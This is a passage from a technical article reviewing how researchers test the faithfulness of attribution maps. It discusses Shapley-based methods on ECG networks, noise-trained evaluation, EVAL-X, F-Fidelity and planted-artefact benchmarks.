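second score = A(top) × [1 − A(bottom)] / ( A(top) + [1 − A(bottom)] )

This is a harmonic mean without the usual factor of 2, so its maximum is 0.5 instead of 1. The published values are hard to reconcile with the formula. For Shapley sampling with the transformer on heart traces, the first score is 0.619 and the second is 0.228. The formula then gives an A(bottom) of 0.64, which would mean that corrupting the least relevant steps did more damage than corrupting the most relevant ones. Turbé and colleagues may have calculated the second score separately for each signal, or without the flat extension. The first score is easier to interpret.

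### Results on heart traces

The researchers compared six attribution methods. Shapley sampling approximates Shapley values using randomly selected feature orders, and KernelShap approximates them by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on partly hidden signals. GradShap and DeepLiftShap combine the Shapley approach with gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively. The table shows the first score on the heart traces.

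| Method | Bi-LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |
| KernelShap | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| GradShap | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |

Shapley sampling scored highest in eight of the nine combinations of three datasets and three networks, tying with GradShap in one of them. In the ninth, the convolutional network on heart traces, DeepLiftShap scored much higher than the other methods. Shapley sampling took the most computation of the six methods.

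Turbé and colleagues write that corrupting the most relevant steps consistently did more damage than corrupting random ones, but in their own figures KernelShap scored below random removal in four of the nine cases. The gaps are small and the study gives no margins of error, so the safest reading is that KernelShap was no better than random in those cases. One likely reason is that it has to estimate thousands of values from a limited number of altered signals. Shapley sampling estimates the same quantity and did far better, so the problem seems to be KernelShap's approximation rather than Shapley values themselves.

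Integrated Gradients beat random removal in all nine cases, although it did worse than random in ROAR on ImageNet. The data and networks differ too much to attribute the difference in results to the test alone.

A good average can hide bad explanations of individual signals. In an example from *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) corrupted the top 15% of steps in artificial signals according to DeepSHAP (also called DeepLiftShap), and the average drop was 0.66. Of the four signals they show, two had a large drop, and their top steps lay close together in the informative part. The other two had an extremely small drop, and their top steps were scattered over the whole signal. Wei and colleagues therefore also measure the shape of the distribution of drops. They acknowledge that a small drop doesn't always mean a bad map, because a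 signal far from the border between two classes can be heavily corrupted before the prediction changes.

### What the size of an attribution means

All six methods are supposed to divide the network's output among the features, so a step with an attribution of 0.1 should account for twice as much of the output as a step with 0.05. Turbé and colleagues checked this by comparing two shares at each level of corruption. The first is the share of the total positive attribution that the noise has covered. The second is the drop in the output, divided by the drop when noise covers every step with a positive attribution. If attributions add up, the two shares should be equal.

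None of the methods followed this line. The researchers conclude that attributions can be used to rank the time steps but not to measure how much each one contributes.

This is a useful warning for a doctor who reads a dark red patch as "twice as important", but it doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong. If a network needs two features together, a Shapley-based method correctly gives each of them half the credit, yet corrupting either one removes the whole effect. The methods also define a missing step differently from the test. Shapley sampling replaces it with the average value at that point in the beat, while the test uses noise.

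### The check against cardiology

Finally, the researchers examined the maps for right bundle branch block, a condition they had chosen after talking to clinicians. Shapley sampling highlighted one compact region of the trace, which matched a feature cardiologists use to diagnose the block. The KernelShap map was scattered and had no clear centre. The Shapley map also indicated that the network relied almost entirely on a single lead, although doctors use criteria from several.

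Like a clinician's rating, the match with cardiology shows that the map is plausible but not that it is faithful. The match wasn't needed to choose a method here, because Shapley sampling already had the best computed scores on the transformer. If those scores are trustworthy, developers can use the map to learn about the network. For example, if they learn that it depends on one lead, they can expect trouble when that electrode is loose.

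That prediction would be easy to test by replacing the lead with noise and measuring accuracy, but the study reports no such experiment. The evidence is also mostly illustrative, with no count of how many patients' maps showed the same pattern.

### Signals with known informative parts

The artificial signals were designed so that the informative parts are known. Each signal has six channels of 500 time steps, and every channel contains a slow background wave. Two randomly chosen channels each also contain a faster wave that lasts 100 steps, with a frequency between 10 and 50. The other four channels may contain a square wave as a distraction. The network has to decide whether the frequencies of the two faster waves add up to at least 60.

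The informative parts make up 200 of the 3,000 values, or 6.7%. To do well, a network has to recognise the frequencies of both waves rather than measure something simple such as the average height of the signal. A classifier that detected only one of the two frequencies could be right about 75% of the time, while the three networks were right on 93% to 96% of the test signals.

### Whether distribution shift is gone

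These signals can also be used to test the claim that corruption only removes information. Half of the signals belong to each class, so a classifier given neither wave should be about 50% confident, a drop of about 0.5. Yet Shapley sampling and GradShap both scored 0.943 on the transformer. Since the score is an average height of the curve, the network's confidence in its original answer must have fallen by at least 94% on average, which means it became almost certain of the opposite answer.

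Lost information could explain part of this, because corrupting only one wave can leave evidence for the other class. If the frequencies are 45 and 20 and only the 20 remains visible, the chance that the sum reaches 60 is 27%. But by a rough calculation from how the signals were generated, even the most damaging choice would leave an ideal classifier about 42% confident on average, a drop of 0.58. Lost information doesn't explain the rest, which probably occurred because the transformer treated the noise, or what was left of a damaged wave, as a sign of a different frequency.

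The reason may be that a good attribution map concentrates the noise on the two waves, whereas training spreads it in random blocks over the whole signal. Even if the program corrupts 80% of a signal in blocks of seven, the chance that the noise covers a whole wave of 100 steps is only around 4%, and at 50% it is less than 0.01%. The training data therefore contained almost no signals like those the best maps produce, in which a whole wave is missing. Random removal, the control, produces signals much more like the training data, so this flaw could widen the gap between good maps and the control.

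The ranking of the methods may still be right, since a map has to find the waves to do this much damage. But the scores can't support the claim that distribution shift has disappeared. Wei and colleagues repeat this claim in their follow-up, which uses the same training.

Mask leakage is a smaller danger here than in ROAR because the training blocks are placed at random, so the network cannot learn a link between their position and the diagnosis. Leakage is still possible, though. Right bundle branch block widens the main spike of the heartbeat, and a patch of noise over a healthy spike might look like a wide one. The network would then be responding to the location of the noise rather than to the signal it covers. Turbé and colleagues did not check for this.

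Like the approach of Hase and colleagues, this one can't test a finished network that a hospital has already bought, and training that network further with noise would change it somewhat. Noise in training may also change what a network relies on, because using several signs of the disease works better than using one when any stretch of the signal can go missing. Results for networks trained with noise may therefore not apply to ordinary ones.

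### Other ways to train on random masks

Three other groups also train on random masks, but they differ in which network they test.

| Approach | Network tested | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Turbé and colleagues | The explained network | Noise blocks in the original training |
| EVAL-X (Jethani and colleagues) | A separate network | One new network per dataset |
| F-Fidelity (Zheng and colleagues) | A fine-tuned copy of the explained network | One fine-tuning per explained network |
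| Madsen and colleagues | The explained language model | Masked words in the usual fine-tuning |

All four save a lot of computation compared with ROAR, because one round of training serves every attribution method and every level of removal.

EVAL-X measures the explained network least directly. Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, hiding each feature with 50% probability, and use it to measure how well the selected features predict the label in the data. A map that faithfully shows a network relying on poorly predictive features would therefore get a poor score.

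The 50% rule also leaves the evaluator unfamiliar with some inputs. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the evaluator nearly always sees between 350 and 434 of them during training. L2X, the method that encoded the digit in the position of a single pixel, was then judged on inputs with one visible pixel. The evaluator had practically never seen such inputs, which could partly explain its low accuracy. The conclusion about L2X probably still holds, since one pixel contains little information about a digit. Jethani and colleagues also compared the evaluator with separate networks trained for each subset of features and found similar results. Drawing the share of hidden features at random, as Turbé and colleagues do, would train the evaluator more evenly across different numbers of visible pixels.

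In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues used a similar evaluator to test explanations of the same diagnosis, right bundle branch block, on heart traces from another dataset. They revealed the top-ranked features step by step and averaged the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to the correct answer. When the methods explained the predicted class, SHAP scored higher than Integrated Gradients, at −0.097 against −0.128. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 91% and 88%, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. In the Geneva study, by contrast, Integrated Gradients was far ahead of KernelShap, the best-known way of computing SHAP values, on all three networks.

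The two studies may not contradict each other, because one test reveals the top features, the other corrupts them, and the networks were different. Still, a developer of an ECG system would choose differently depending on which study they relied on.

The evaluator also makes errors. In theory, an explanation that doesn't depend on the class can't, on average, make the correct answer more likely than the full input does. Two such methods slightly exceeded that limit on retinal photographs and discharge notes, which roughly indicates how far off the evaluator's probabilities were.

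F-Fidelity stays closer to the explained network because it uses a fine-tuned copy of that network. Zheng and colleagues remove only a random part of the top-ranked features, and never more than β, the largest share of an input that they hid during fine-tuning. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, β is 10% and a map marks 4,000 pixels as important. Removing half of the marked pixels would take out 2,000, but the limit reduces this to 1,000. They repeat the removal with different random choices and average the results.

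The limit controls how many pixels are removed, but not where they are. The removed pixels all lie inside the selected region, whereas during fine-tuning they could be anywhere, so this is a milder form of the problem with the artificial signals. Removing only part of a region can also miss the importance of redundant information. If half of a tumour is enough for the diagnosis, removing the other half may not change the result.

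Much of the benefit seems to come from partial removal rather than fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues also tested partial removal without fine-tuning on their deliberately worsened maps. In three of four image comparisons, this recovered the correct order of the maps when they removed top-ranked pixels. In the fourth, Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning raised the rank correlation with the correct order from −0.20 to 0.60. On the boiler sensors, it raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.86 when the researchers removed low-ranked readings.

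On film reviews and yes-or-no questions, fine-tuning made no real difference because hiding words from the original model already gave the correct order. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise developers to hide random features first and see how fast accuracy falls. If it stays high, the simpler test without fine-tuning is enough.

Their method may also indicate how many features matter. Once the number of removed features has reached its limit, a larger selection only mixes unimportant features in with the important ones, so removal does less damage. Zheng and colleagues proved, under idealised assumptions, that the score rises until the selection contains all the features in the most important group. This assumes that the map ranks the features correctly, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

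Madsen and colleagues come closest to testing the model that people will use. A language model usually needs fine-tuning for its task anyway, so they mask some words during that step and deploy the resulting model. Other masked language models are normally trained with only 12% or 15% of the words hidden, far less than a faithfulness test requires.

Madsen and colleagues also test whether masked inputs are out of distribution for the network, whereas Turbé and colleagues assume they are not. They mask held-out texts at random and record the values inside the network, which gives a normal range for each value. They then mask texts according to an explanation, calculate how unusual the internal values are, and combine the results into a single probability for the whole test set. A very low probability suggests that the masked texts are out of distribution. The same check on the heart-trace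 networks would have been a better basis for the claim about distribution shift than the training procedure alone.

### Planting known evidence

Another approach is to plant evidence in artificial signals and check whether the map highlights it. This test doesn't require corrupting the signals, so distribution shift doesn't arise. An earlier benchmark for time series planted the evidence by shifting part of each signal up or down. Turbé and colleagues object that such a test assumes the network uses all of the planted information and nothing else, when it may ignore some of that information or use other parts of the signal.

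The objection also applies to Turbé and colleagues' own signals. The informative wave completes between two and ten cycles in its 100 steps, depending on its frequency. A network could probably measure a fast wave from a small part of it, and a faithful map would then leave the rest blank. They therefore rank the methods by corrupting these signals, as they do with the heart traces, rather than by measuring overlap with the known waves.

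Zhou and colleagues addressed the second half of the objection by randomising the labels of their bird photographs before planting the artefacts. In the general version of their method, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a network's expected accuracy without the artefact is at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and analysed the 70% that classified more than 95% of the test images correctly.

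This step is easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which dogs and birds always appeared on different backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures could recognise the classes from either the background or the animal alone, so nobody could say which a faithful map should mark. The test's designers had assumed that a correct map should mark only the background.

A network can also use the absence of an artefact as evidence. If one class has a watermark at the top of the picture and the other has it at the bottom, the network may use only the top edge and assign pictures with no watermark there to the second class. A faithful map would then highlight the empty top edge in those pictures. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both edges as correct for every picture.

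They don't require a map to cover the whole artefact. Their main measure is the share of the attribution that falls inside the planted region, so a map that marks only one letter of a watermark can get a perfect score. This allows for a network that needs only that letter, but the map would get the same score if the network used the whole watermark.
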